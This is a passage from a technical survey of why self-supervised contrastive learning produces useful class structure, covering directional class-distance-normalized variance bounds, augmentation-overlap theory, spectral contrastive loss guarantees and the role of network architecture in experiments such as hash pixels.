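These definitions follow *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, March 2026). The CDNV adds the spread of both classes, while the directional CDNV uses only the spread of class $i$. The 2025 paper by Luthra and colleagues that introduced the directional ratio uses the spread of one class in both ratios, and a September 2026 paper uses the spread of both classes in each. Values from different papers can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same embeddings.

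The four images on a circle show how far apart the two ratios can be. In the order cat, cat, dog, dog, each image lies 0.71 from its class mean, so the spread of each class is 0.5. The means are 1.41 apart, which is 2 when squared, so the CDNV is $(0.5+0.5)/2 = 0.5$. But the two cats differ only in the direction at right angles to the line between the means, and so do the two dogs. The directional CDNV is therefore 0, and the classes are perfectly separable even though each is loose.

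If a class varies equally in all directions of a 2,048-dimensional space, only 1/2,048 of its variance lies along any one line, so its directional CDNV will be much smaller than its total CDNV. Comparing how the two ratios change during training is more informative than comparing their sizes.

### Why the line between the means matters

Suppose we know both class means exactly and use them in a nearest-centroid classifier. Take an image of class $i$ with embedding $z$, and write $d$ for the distance between the means. Let $X = (z-\mu_i)\cdot u_{ij}$ be the distance that $z$ has moved from its own mean towards the other one. Expanding the squares gives

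$$\|z-\mu_j\|^2-\|z-\mu_i\|^2 = d^2-2dX.$$

Movement at right angles to the line adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it doesn't affect which mean is closer. The classifier makes a mistake only when $X \ge d/2$, that is, when the image has moved at least halfway to the other mean (counting ties as mistakes).

The average of $X$ is zero and its variance is $d^2\tilde V_{ij}$. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ can exceed a threshold $t$. The probability is at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. With $t=d/2$, the factor $d^2$ cancels and the limit becomes

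$$\Pr(\text{mistake}) \le \frac{\tilde V_{ij}}{\tilde V_{ij}+1/4}.$$

This fraction is at most four times the directional CDNV, which gives a simpler bound. If the directional CDNV is 1/32, the error is at most 12.5% by the simpler bound and at most 11.1% by the fraction itself.

No constant smaller than 4 works for every distribution. For a directional CDNV of 1/32, suppose that one ninth of the images of class $i$ lie exactly halfway to the other mean, while the remaining eight ninths lie $d/16$ from $\mu_i$ in the opposite direction. The average position is still $\mu_i$, the variance is $d^2/32$, and the error is one ninth, or 11.1%. The same construction works for any directional CDNV. As the directional CDNV approaches zero, the ratio of the error to the directional CDNV approaches 4, so a bound with a constant of 3.9 fails when the directional CDNV is small enough.

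Real errors may be much lower, because the bound uses only the mean and the variance. If $X$ followed a normal distribution, a directional CDNV of 1/32 would give an error of about 0.2%. The bound also weakens quickly as the number of classes grows, because it adds up the possible errors for every pair. With 100 classes and a directional CDNV of 1/32 for each pair, the sum is 99 times 12.5%, which is far above 100%, so the bound is uninformative. To guarantee an error below 50%, the average directional CDNV would have to be less than about 1/800.

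### Learning the means from a few labels

In practice, a classifier has to estimate the class means from $m$ labelled images per class. The estimates are slightly wrong in every direction, so the line between them is tilted relative to the line between the true means. Spread at right angles to the true line then has a component along the estimated one, so the total CDNV also affects the error, though less as $m$ grows.

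In 2025, Luthra and colleagues proved that for two classes and at least ten labelled images of each, the error is at most 14 times the average directional CDNV plus $28.5/m$ times the average CDNV. The March 2026 bound replaces the 14 with 4. When the two classes have equal spread, its full form is

$$4\tilde V + \big(\sqrt{E_1}+\sqrt{E_2}+\sqrt{E_3}\big)^2,$$

with $E_1 = (4V^2+V)/m$ and $E_2 = V/m$. The term $E_3$ depends on how often embeddings lie unusually far from their class mean, and it shrinks at least as fast as $1/m^2$.

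The table compares the two guarantees when the directional CDNV is 1/32 and the CDNV is 2, with equal spread in both classes and no unusually distant embeddings. The 2025 definition gives a CDNV of 1 instead of 2.

| Labelled images per class | 2025 bound | March 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 100% | over 100% |
| 100 | 72% | 48% |
| 500 | 49% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 44% | 12.5% |

Earlier bounds, designed for networks trained on labels, were proportional to the total CDNV. With a CDNV of 2, they would give no guarantee, however many labels were available. The newer bounds are better suited to self-supervised features, but they still require a fair number of labels when the total spread is large, and they give no guarantee in this example with ten images per class.

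Luthra and colleagues tested the March 2026 bound on frozen encoders from several self-supervised methods, and on CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions. They picked two mini-ImageNet classes at random, estimated each class's mean from $m$ images, and averaged over five repetitions. At moderate values of $m$, the new bound fell below 50%, the error rate of guessing, while the 2025 bound stayed above it. The vision-only encoders had trained on ImageNet, which contains all the mini-ImageNet classes, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar classes.

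### How classes form during training

Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) reported the first detailed measurements in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*. They worked mostly with VICReg, a method without negatives. It pulls the two views of an image together, while a separate regularisation term keeps the features varied and uncorrelated. After training a network on CIFAR-100, they applied a nearest-centroid classifier to the training data in two ways. When each image was its own class, with its augmented copies as members, accuracy was close to 100%. With the 100 real classes, it was about 41%, compared with 1% expected from guessing and 100% for a network trained on labels.

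Copies of the same image came together early in training, and this clustering then levelled off. Clustering by class kept improving, as did clustering by the dataset's 20 broader categories, such as fish. The loss term that pulls views together improved little over training, and most of the later progress came from the regularisation term. In contrastive terms, this resembles alignment that levels off early while the embeddings continue to spread out.

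Ben-Shaul and colleagues tested whether any set of labels would have done as well by taking labels from another network at different stages of its training. These labels were nearly arbitrary early on and later approached the real classes. The self-supervised features became much better at predicting the meaningful labels but improved little on the arbitrary ones. CDNV also fell for meaningful labels relative to arbitrary ones, entirely because the distance between class means grew, while the relative spread within classes stayed about the same. Ben-Shaul and colleagues said they could not explain why the regularisation term favours real classes.

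In 2025 experiments by Luthra and colleagues, SimCLR-style training reduced directional class-distance-normalized variance (CDNV) about tenfold but total CDNV only modestly. Training without same-class negatives reduced both substantially, which is consistent with the higher accuracy of those networks.

In the March 2026 paper, Luthra and colleagues extended the measurements to four methods, each trained from scratch on mini-ImageNet for 1,000 passes through the data. The methods were SimCLR, VICReg, MAE (which reconstructs hidden parts of an image) and DINOv2 (which trains one network to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself). Directional CDNV fell from between about 1/2 and 2 to between about 1/8 and 1/32. Total CDNV fell only modestly and in some cases rose for a while. The pattern held on training and test images, and when the researchers merged the 100 classes into ten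 broad groups such as birds and dogs. Within-class spread along the line between class means shrank quickly, while a large amount of spread remained in other directions.

For two classes, a final ratio of 1/32 gives the error bound of 12.5% derived above, but a ratio of 1/8 gives only 50%, or 33% with the sharper form. The measurements are therefore more impressive as a description of the features than as a guarantee of their accuracy. They also weaken the case that instance discrimination produces directional compactness, because only SimCLR among the four methods contrasts an image with negatives, and MAE does not match two views at all.

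### Many labellings at once

The remaining spread within a class can be useful for other tasks. Suppose that the four images on the circle are, in order, an indoor cat, an outdoor cat, an outdoor dog and an indoor dog. The line from cats to dogs is at right angles to the line from indoor to outdoor scenes. Both labellings have a CDNV of 0.5 and a directional CDNV of 0, so a linear classifier can learn either one perfectly. The difference between the two cats, which seems unwanted when the task is to recognise animals, separates indoor from outdoor scenes.

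The same construction works for more labels. With ten independent yes-or-no labels, we place the images at the corners of a ten-dimensional cube, so that each label has its own direction. The directional CDNV is 0 for every label, but the CDNV is 4.5 because each class contains all the variation in the other nine labels. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* for embeddings that are centred and whitened, meaning that every direction has the same variance and different directions are uncorrelated. With $r$ dimensions and two equally common classes, the CDNV is at least $(r-1)/2$. For 128 dimensions that is 63.5, even when the directional CDNV is 0.

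Small directional CDNVs also explain the right angles. If the indoor–outdoor line pointed partly along the cat–dog line, indoor and outdoor dogs would sit at different positions along the cat–dog line, which would increase the directional CDNV for animals. In their March 2026 paper, Luthra and colleagues proved a bound on this angle for independent labellings with equally common classes. For two yes-or-no labellings whose class means are equally far apart, the cosine of the angle between the lines is at most $2\sqrt{\tilde V}$, where $\tilde V$ is the larger directional CDNV of the two classes in either labelling. When $\tilde V$ is 1/32, the cosine is at most about 0.35, so the lines are at least 69 degrees apart.

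They tested the prediction on artificial 64-by-64-pixel images in which colour, background style, shape and size varied independently. They trained a ResNet-18 on them with self-supervised losses and computed the lines between class means for each of the four labellings. Before training, lines from different labellings overlapped substantially in direction. During training, the typical cosine between them fell quickly and settled near zero.

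The drop from the untrained network's high cosines is more informative than the final values near zero, which are normal for unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The experiment also satisfies the theorem's main condition by design. In ordinary photographs, labels are often related. For example, dogs appear on beaches more often than cats do, so some overlap between the line for animals and the line for settings would be accurate. The September 2026 paper accounts for such relationships by adding the correlation between the labels to its bound. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, Luthra and colleagues found that the lines for different attributes overlapped less when the features captured those attributes well.

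### Adding compactness to the contrastive loss

Directional CDNV connects the geometry of the features to classification error, but the contrastive loss doesn't appear in the bound. The internal discrepancy proposed by Wang and colleagues in October 2026 connects the two. As described earlier, it is the average distance between the mean embedding of an image's positives and the mean embedding of its class. Their bound is

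$$L_{\text{class}}(f) \le L_{\text{contrastive}}(f) + \eta\,\mathrm{Disc}(f).$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the loss of a classifier that uses the class means as its weights. The constant $\eta$ is the most that the contrastive loss can change when the positive's embedding moves by one unit. For InfoNCE with embeddings of length 1, we can take $\eta = 1/\tau$.

The proof replaces individual embeddings with means. Because the loss is convex, replacing each negative with its class mean and the positive with the average of all the image's positives cannot raise the loss on average. Replacing that average with the class mean then turns the contrastive loss into the classifier's loss. This last replacement can raise the loss by at most $\eta$ times the distance between the two means, and the average of that distance is the internal discrepancy.

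The values below are for the four images on a circle, with one negative drawn from all four and a temperature of 1.

| | Cat, cat, dog, dog | Cat, dog, cat, dog |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Internal discrepancy | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Bound on the classifier's loss | 1.07 | 1.36 |
| Actual classifier's loss | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The bound ranks the two orders correctly, which the contrastive loss alone cannot do. But guessing gives a loss of 0.69, and the bound does not guarantee better than that even for the order in which the classes are perfectly separable. Like total CDNV, the internal discrepancy includes spread in every direction, even directions that do not affect the classifier.

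Some term of this kind is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues constructed encoders whose contrastive loss is arbitrarily close to the minimum, even though every class has mean zero and so a classifier based on the means performs at chance. With many negatives, the bound is nearly exact for these encoders.

They also tried to reduce the discrepancy without labels, by adding a loss that pulls together any two embeddings already within a set distance of each other. With a weight of 0.02, linear-probe accuracy rose from 91.73% to 91.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.09% to 81.40% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The second gain is not much larger than the variation between runs. With a weight of 1, accuracy fell to 81.51% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.32% to 65.87% on CIFAR-100. The added loss pulls nearby embeddings together even when they belong to different classes.

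### Explanation or redescription

All of these measures use labels that the encoder never sees in training, so they can distinguish real classes from random groups, which the bound on the difference between contrastive losses could not do. Using labels also raises the question of whether a small directional CDNV explains why a classifier succeeds or merely restates that it does.

For whitened features and two equally common classes, measuring the directional CDNV is equivalent to measuring how well a linear probe fits the labels. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variation in the labels that a least-squares linear probe reproduces when the classes are labelled +1 and −1. A result by Luthra and colleagues in the September 2026 paper implies that the directional CDNV, summed over both classes, is exactly $(1-R^2)/(2R^2)$. For example, a value of 1/32 for each class corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.89.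 They confirmed the formula on the face photographs by estimating its two sides from separate halves of the data, but since the formula is an identity, the agreement mainly shows that the estimates are reliable.

The title of the March 2026 paper is therefore right in a limited sense. The theorem explains why a nearest-centroid classifier needs few labels when features have little spread along the lines between classes, and why the same features can serve several tasks. It also shows that self-supervised learning need not make classes compact to succeed. But the theorem assumes this geometry, and its proof doesn't involve the training task, the augmentations or the network.

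The internal discrepancy has the same gap. Wang and colleagues show that several assumptions in earlier theories each limit the discrepancy or one of its components. For example, the discrepancy can be small if the views of different dogs are similar enough and the encoder is smooth enough to give them similar embeddings. An explanation of class structure has to come from these assumptions because they concern the data and the encoder rather than the labels alone.

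## Overlapping augmentations and the role of the architecture

The leading explanation for why classes form without labels is that images of the same class can produce similar views. Close-up crops of two cars may both show little more than a tyre. An encoder that gives all views of each car nearly the same embedding must then give the two cars similar embeddings. Theorems built on this idea guarantee good features when enough views overlap, but ordinary augmentations may produce very little overlap. Without any overlap, some encoders with the lowest possible loss are useless. A full explanation must therefore also include the network's architecture and training, because they determine which low-loss encoder results.

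### A chain of three cars

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) give the most recent form of the argument in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, which extends the 2022 paper *Chaos is a Ladder*. They define an augmentation graph in which each image is a node, and two images are linked if they can be augmented into the same view.

Suppose a dataset contains photographs of a red, a blue and a white car. Crops of the red and blue cars can produce the same view of a tyre, and crops of the blue and white cars can produce the same view of a headlight. The red and white cars have no view in common. If alignment is perfect, all views of the red car, including the tyre, map to one point on the sphere. The tyre is also a view of the blue car, so the blue car's views map to that point too, and so do the white car's, because it shares the headlight view with the blue car. All three cars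 therefore have the same embedding, although each positive pair contains views of only one photograph.

Real alignment is imperfect, so suppose that any two views of one photograph are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. Then any view of the red car is within $\varepsilon$ of the tyre, the tyre is within $\varepsilon$ of the headlight, and the headlight is within $\varepsilon$ of any view of the white car. Views of the red and white cars are therefore at most $3\varepsilon$ apart. This guarantee weakens quickly as chains get longer. If two views of the same photograph always have a similarity of at least 0.9, the angle between them is at most 26 degrees. Views of the red and white cars can then be up to 78 degrees apart, a similarity of only 0.22. With a fourth car in the chain, the ends can be more than a right angle apart.

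Shared views also remove the symmetry that caused the problem in the example of four images on a circle, where a cat and a dog could swap places, along with all their views, without changing the loss. If two cats share a view, that view has only one embedding, so it cannot move with one cat and stay with the other.

The same mechanism can merge different classes. If a small crop of blue sky could come from a photograph of either a car or a sailing boat, perfect alignment would give the car and the boat the same embedding. The argument therefore holds only if there are many links within classes and very few between them. In the model by Arora and colleagues, where a positive can be any image of the class, the views of a class overlap completely.

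### Guarantees based on overlap

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved an influential guarantee that needs only partial overlap, in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*. Their graph has a node for each view rather than each image, and the weight of a link is the probability that the two views form a positive pair. They replaced InfoNCE with the spectral contrastive loss,

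$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big],$$

where $x^+$ is the positive of $x$ and $x^-$ is an independent view. This loss is easier to analyse because minimising it is a standard problem in linear algebra. Write $w_{xx'}$ for the weight of the link between two views and $w_x$ for the probability of drawing view $x$. Up to a constant, the loss is the squared error in approximating the matrix with entries $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$ by products of rescaled embeddings. With $d$ dimensions, the best approximation uses the matrix's $d$ leading eigenvectors, which reveal how the graph divides into groups.

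The guarantee uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \le \lambda_2 \le \dots$ of the identity matrix minus this matrix. If the graph consists of more than $d$ separate pieces, $\lambda_{d+1}$ is zero, and it is larger when the graph is hard to cut into that many pieces. In a form that Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, use, the error of a linear classifier is at most about

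$$c_1\frac{\alpha}{\lambda_{d+1}} + c_2\,\frac{d\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}}(f)-\min \mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}}\big)}{(\lambda_{d+1}-\lambda_d)^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the lowest possible error rate when predicting an image's class from one of its views, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants.

In a small example with two cat images and two dog images, each image produces a view of its own with probability $1-s$ and a view it shares with the other image of its class with probability $s$. The four smallest eigenvalues are 0, 0, $s$ and $s$. Every view reveals the class, so $\alpha$ is zero. With two dimensions, the bound is the excess loss multiplied by $2/s^2$ and the constant $c_2$. The multiplier $2/s^2$ is 8 when half of all views are shared, but 20,000 when only 1% are. With so little overlap, the theorem gives almost no guarantee unless training gets extremely close to the minimum.

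Zhang and colleagues proved a guarantee for InfoNCE itself, with $M$ negatives, a temperature of 1 and the positive left out of the denominator. After rescaling both losses so that the number of negatives and the number of classes do not affect them, the loss of a classifier that uses the class means satisfies

$$L_{\text{class}} \le L_{\text{contrastive}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

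In this bound, $\alpha$ is the probability that the two views in a positive pair have different labels, and $D$ is the length of the longest chain needed to connect two images of a class (3 for the cars, counting images). The proof replaces each positive with the mean of its class. The resulting error depends on the spread of the class, which the chain limits. A similar lower bound holds, so the two losses become equal if alignment is perfect, augmentations never change the label and the number of negatives is unlimited.

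The bound is loose outside that ideal case. Suppose $D$ is 3, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 (a similarity of 0.995), 1% of positive pairs have different labels, and there are 65,536 negatives. The three extra terms then add up to 1.01. On this scale, with ten classes, a perfect classifier's loss is only 0.93 lower than the loss from guessing. The ideal case also conflicts with the measurements of compactness. Perfect alignment would shrink every connected class to a point, but the networks Luthra and colleagues measured kept most of their within-class spread.

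Exact overlap is a strict requirement, since two photographs of tyres will rarely match pixel for pixel. Weiran Huang and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that adapted the temperature, require only similar views. In their condition, each class has a core containing at least a share $\sigma$ of its images, and any two images in the core have a pair of views within a distance $\delta$ of each other. They also assume that the encoder multiplies distances by at most a constant $\iota$. We can then go from any view of one core image to any view of another in three steps, moving first to the view in the close pair, then to its match in the second image, and then to the chosen view of that image. The middle step changes the embedding by at most $\iota\delta$ and the other two by at most $\varepsilon$ each, so the embeddings of the two images are at most $\iota\delta + 2\varepsilon$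 apart.

In their October 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues used this to show that the internal discrepancy is at most $\sigma^2(\iota\delta+2\varepsilon)+2(1-\sigma^2)$ for embeddings of length 1. If $\iota\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.1, this limit is 0.30 when the core is the whole class and 0.62 when it is 90% of the class, so a few unusual images weaken the guarantee a lot. The condition is also stricter than requiring a chain in one respect, because every pair of core images must have similar views. More importantly, it depends on the smoothness of the encoder as well as on the data.

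### Varying the strength of augmentations

The overlap theory predicts that accuracy should rise as stronger augmentations link images of the same class, then fall when they start to link different classes. Zhang and colleagues first confirmed this on artificial data, with two groups of points around opposite poles of a sphere and random noise as the augmentation. Accuracy peaked at the noise level that connected the points within each group without connecting the two groups. It fell to 50% with much stronger noise.

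They then trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with random cropping at different strengths. To draw the graph, they made 20 views of each image in a sample and linked two images if their closest views were similar enough.

| Share of the image in each crop | Links in the graph | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 100% | Most images isolated | 25% |
| 8% to 100% | 96.4% within a class | 75% |
| 1% to 3% | 87.6% between classes | 29% |

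With ten equally common classes, about 90% of random links would join different classes, so the smallest crops left almost no information about class in the graph.

The pattern fits the theory, but Tian and colleagues found the same rise and fall and explained it by how much information the views share. The counts of links are more specific evidence. However, Zhang and colleagues measured similarity in the features of a pretrained network, because comparing pixels is a poor way to judge whether two views show the same thing. A link in their graph therefore means that two views have similar features in that network, not that the two images can produce an identical view, which the theorem about chains requires.

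### Identifying the source of a view

Saunshi and colleagues tested directly whether different images produce the same views. For each class of CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18, with one output per image, to identify which of the class's 5,000 training images a view came from. On new views of the same images, it was right more than 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.02% for guessing. The result held for SimCLR's full set of augmentations and for weaker versions. No classifier could do this if images of the same class often shared views.

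They also proved that such a low error rate limits the eigenvalues in the guarantee by HaoChen, Wei and colleagues. If the embedding has far fewer dimensions than there are images, an error rate of 0.5% means that $\lambda_{d+1}$ is at most about 0.01. The guarantee then multiplies $\alpha$ by at least 100 and the excess loss by at least 10,000 times the number of dimensions, apart from constants.

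This is strong evidence against frequent overlap, but it does not show that classes are disconnected, because a single shared view, however rare, is enough to link two images. In the example with two cats and two dogs, suppose that 1% of views are shared. The best classifier has to guess between two images for those views and identifies the rest correctly, so it is right 99.5% of the time, yet the two cats are still linked. Saunshi and colleagues also used crops that kept at least 30% of the image, whereas the most successful crops in the table above could be as small as 8%, and smaller crops should overlap more. However, the existing guarantees become very weak when a class is connected only through rare links.

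### A useless encoder with the lowest loss

If views of different images never overlap, the loss alone cannot guarantee good performance on a downstream task. Saunshi and colleagues proved this by shuffling embeddings between images. Their argument applies to any encoder and any task with two equally common classes. If embeddings can have any length, replacing the embedding of each view with the average for its image cannot raise the loss, so we can assume that all views of an image share one embedding. Reassigning these embeddings among the images then leaves the loss unchanged, as it did with the four images on a circle.

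It remains to show that some order is bad for the task, which is a matter of counting. There are almost $2^N$ ways to divide $N$ images into two equal classes, but linear classifiers on $N$ points in $d$ dimensions can produce only about $N^d$ different divisions. When $d$ is much smaller than $N$, most labellings are far from all of these. Some order of the points therefore gives the real classes one of those labellings, and the error of the best linear classifier is at least

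$$\frac12 - O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log N}{N}}\right).$$

For ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs and 128 dimensions, the constants in the proof give an error of at least 47%.

The averaging step does not work if embeddings must have length 1, because an average of such vectors is usually shorter. In that case, each view of a dog takes the embedding of the boat view made with the same random settings, such as crop position and colour change. This leaves the loss unchanged because every image goes through the same random procedure.

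Since the shuffle works for any encoder, it also works for one with the lowest possible loss. A guarantee that uses only the augmentations, the number of dimensions and the value of the loss must therefore allow for an error close to 50%. The proof shows that a useless encoder exists, but training may never produce it.

### The hypercube example

Saunshi and colleagues illustrated the importance of the network with an example simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first ten. An augmentation multiplies the other 40 by a random number between 0 and 1. It changes only what is irrelevant to the label, as an ideal augmentation would, but the signs still identify the original input, so different inputs never share a view.

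Suppose each input consists of two numbers, the label $a$ and a number $b$ that the augmentation shrinks. One encoder outputs $a$, and another outputs the sign of $b$. The augmentation changes neither output, and both encoders divide the inputs into two equal halves, so they have the same loss, but the second encoder's output contains no information about the label. A linear encoder can output $a$ but cannot compute the sign of $b$. It can only use $b$ itself, which differs between views. On average, the squared difference in $b$ between two views of one input is a quarter of the squared difference between views of two random inputs. A linear encoder therefore aligns views less well if it uses $b$ than if it uses only $a$.

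The results for the full example were as follows.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Trained two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Among the trained encoders, the linear one had the highest loss and the highest accuracy. The training procedure was important too. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the accuracy of the two-layer network by 15 points with almost no change in the loss. (The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by its effect on accuracy, so the gain is probably somewhat flattering.)

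They also proved a guarantee for linear encoders. When the label is the first number, the classification error is at most 320 times the gap between the encoder's spectral loss and the lowest spectral loss any linear encoder can reach. The multiplier is large, but a linear encoder that reaches this minimum has no classification error, even though more flexible encoders could reach a lower loss.

### Hash pixels and news articles

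To see whether real networks behave like this, Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer on CIFAR-10. The MLP-Mixer alternately mixes information across image patches and across features. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations, all three architectures had a similar relationship between loss and accuracy. The relationship differed between them when the researchers removed cropping and then flipping.

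They then removed any possibility of overlap by replacing 16 pixels in every view with a code computed from the original image. These "hash pixels" barely change how the image looks, but they identify its source exactly. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, yet their accuracy was close to guessing. The ResNet ignored the code and learned good features, although its loss was far from the minimum. Overlap is therefore not necessary for success. What saved the ResNet was its failure to use an easy solution to the training task. (Real photographs can contain easy solutions of their own.)

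Another test suggests that the choice of network matters beyond artificial cases like this one, despite the good results with ordinary augmentations. Using the full set of augmentations, the researchers trained a slightly modified ResNet and subtracted the average embedding of an image's class before computing the loss. This removed much of the information that a linear classifier needs, but the contrastive loss could still become small. The result suggests that low-loss encoders with poor features exist even for the augmentations that work well in practice. It is not evidence that ordinary training would produce such an encoder, because the researchers used labels to create this one.

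The experiments on text involved news articles on four topics and three kinds of network. The simplest averaged the embeddings of an article's words and ignored their order. The other two were a GRU, which reads words in sequence, and a small transformer. The researchers tried four ways of making views:

- Deleting a random 30% of the words left the averaging network and the GRU with good features. The transformer reached a very low loss but failed at recognising topics.
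- Shuffling the remaining words as well improved the transformer's accuracy but did not close the gap.
- Using either the first or the second half of an article as a view worked for the averaging network, while both the GRU and the transformer failed.
- Adding the complete article as a third possible view made all three networks succeed.

The averaging network reached about 90% accuracy in every case, despite a somewhat higher loss than the other networks. The last result is hard to explain by overlap, because two articles are less likely to produce the same view when the augmentation sometimes leaves an article unchanged. A plot of two-dimensional embeddings showed how the transformer failed with deleted words. It gave views of the same article almost identical embeddings, but the embeddings had the same overall distribution for different topics. Ordinary training therefore produced something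 close to what the shuffling proof describes.

### Images that only look linked to the network

Two later papers give guarantees that take the network into account. In both, images of a class need not share views, as long as the network cannot easily separate those images without also separating views of the same image.

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, divide the views into groups $S_1,\dots,S_m$, such as classes. Two views of one image fall into different groups with probability at most $\alpha$. To measure how well a function $g$ can split a group $S$, they use the ratio

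$$Q_S(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-g(x^+))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-g(x'))^2\big]},$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are a positive pair in the group and $x'$ is an independent view from the same group. If $g$ separates two parts of the group and never separates the views of an image, the ratio is zero. The constant $\beta$ is a lower limit on this ratio for all groups and for every $g$ that a linear readout of the network can produce.

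In the hypercube example, the inputs that agree on the first ten numbers form a group. The ratio within this group is 1/4 for linear functions, the same as for the single number $b$, but it can be zero for unrestricted functions because they can use the signs. The group therefore counts as connected for linear encoders and disconnected for unrestricted ones, even though the views and the links between them are the same.

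The theorem uses a variant of the spectral loss and says that the squared error of a linear probe is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-\alpha},$$

where $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the shares of views in the largest and smallest groups. With ten equal groups, $\alpha=0.001$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 0.01. The network must be able to represent the groups, and the embedding must have exactly one dimension per group. That second requirement is awkward, because engineers choose the number of dimensions without knowing how many groups there are. With more dimensions than groups, HaoChen and Ma note, the embedding may fill up with the wrong features.

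A more general version of their theorem covers the hypercube. If the label is one of the ten relevant numbers, a linear encoder with ten outputs that minimises the loss allows a linear probe to recover the label perfectly. If the encoder can be any function, some minimisers are useless for that label with up to $2^{49}$ outputs, or about 560 trillion. Restricting the encoder therefore makes the label recoverable, which enlarging the embedding could not realistically do. They proved related results for simple one-layer neural networks, convolutional networks and smooth functions. Smooth functions, for example, treat many small, disconnected clusters as one group if they lie close together.

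Parulekar, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations*, proved a similar result for InfoNCE with any number of negatives. Each output of their encoder is either 1 or −1, so each embedding is a corner of a hypercube. They assume that the views within a cluster, such as dogs, are "intertwined", meaning that any output the network can compute that separates two dogs must also separate some dog from one of its own views. They also assume that some encoder the network can represent sends each cluster to a single corner and uses all corners equally. If the temperature is low enough and there are at least four outputs, the encoders that minimise InfoNCE are exactly the ones that do this.

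An even spread is best among encoders that keep each image together with its views. These encoders all have perfect alignment, so only the negatives affect which has the lowest loss. In part of the proof, Parulekar and colleagues showed that randomly flipping some of the outputs blurs the distribution over corners, which lowers the loss unless the distribution is already even.

They also considered what happens when no ideal encoder exists. The network might then split the dogs between two corners, which would increase the distance between negatives but cause some misalignment. They ruled this out for encoders close to an even spread, but only if splitting a cluster separates enough images from their own views and the number of negatives is very large. If the encoder can be any function, they proved that a minimiser can have an error of at least 50% on a two-class task, no matter what classifier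 is placed on top.

These theorems resolve the contradiction between low overlap and good features in principle. It is less clear how well they describe real networks, since their main assumptions concern the real classes and are hard to check. HaoChen and Ma report that a ResNet-18 can represent only a small number of clusters on CIFAR-10, which supports their account. The hash-pixel experiment also fits, because the ResNet behaved as if it could not easily use the code, while the other two networks used it. But neither theory predicted which architecture would succeed. Both also treat the network as a fixed set of possible functions, so without a theory of training they cannot explain why weight decay improved the same two-layer network so much.

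### What a loss value means

The contrastive loss is a poor basis for comparing networks because of the role the architecture plays. A lower loss may mean that a network has better features, or that it is better at using details that identify individual images. In the hypercube and hash-pixel examples, it meant the latter. The guarantee for linear encoders depends on how far the loss is above the lowest value that the same kind of encoder can reach. Nobody knows that value for a deep network, so a loss of 5.0 could be close to it or far above it.

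The loss is also an unreliable way to compare encoders trained with different augmentations, because changing the augmentations changes how hard the matching task is. When Zhang and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations, the loss was between 4.8 and 5.0 in most cases, while linear-probe accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80%.

They proposed a different measure that also needs no labels. A view is confused if the nearest view of another image is at least as close as the farthest view of the same image, and the confusion rate is the share of views that are confused. The measure is the share of views that are not confused after training, divided by the same share before training. If the confusion rate falls from 80% to 40%, for example, the measure is 0.6/0.2, or 3. With very weak augmentations, few views are confused even before training, so the measure stays close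 to 1.

A version that uses typical distances rather than extreme ones had a correlation of 0.954 with linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy at predicting an image's rotation, an earlier measure that needs no class labels, had a correlation of 0.905. The original version also tracked accuracy on ImageNet. However, these tests varied the augmentations, and a network that relies on hash pixels could also separate views of different images very well. So the measure may be useful for choosing augmentations for a given network, but it has not solved the problem of comparing architectures.

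## What two views of an image preserve

An encoder can match two views of an image only by using information present in both. This suggests that training keeps whatever one view best predicts about another. Two papers from 2026 made this idea precise enough to calculate which tasks the features should be useful for. The calculations also show that the idea is incomplete, because many properties of an image can be equally predictable and the loss does not determine which of them the encoder keeps.

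### The most predictable functions of a view

In *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, the September 2026 paper that tied directional CDNV to linear probes, Luthra and colleagues start from a function $f$ that gives every view a number, such as the amount of orange in it. The two-view operator $T$ replaces this number with its expected value in a second view $X_2$ of the same image, given the first view $X_1$:

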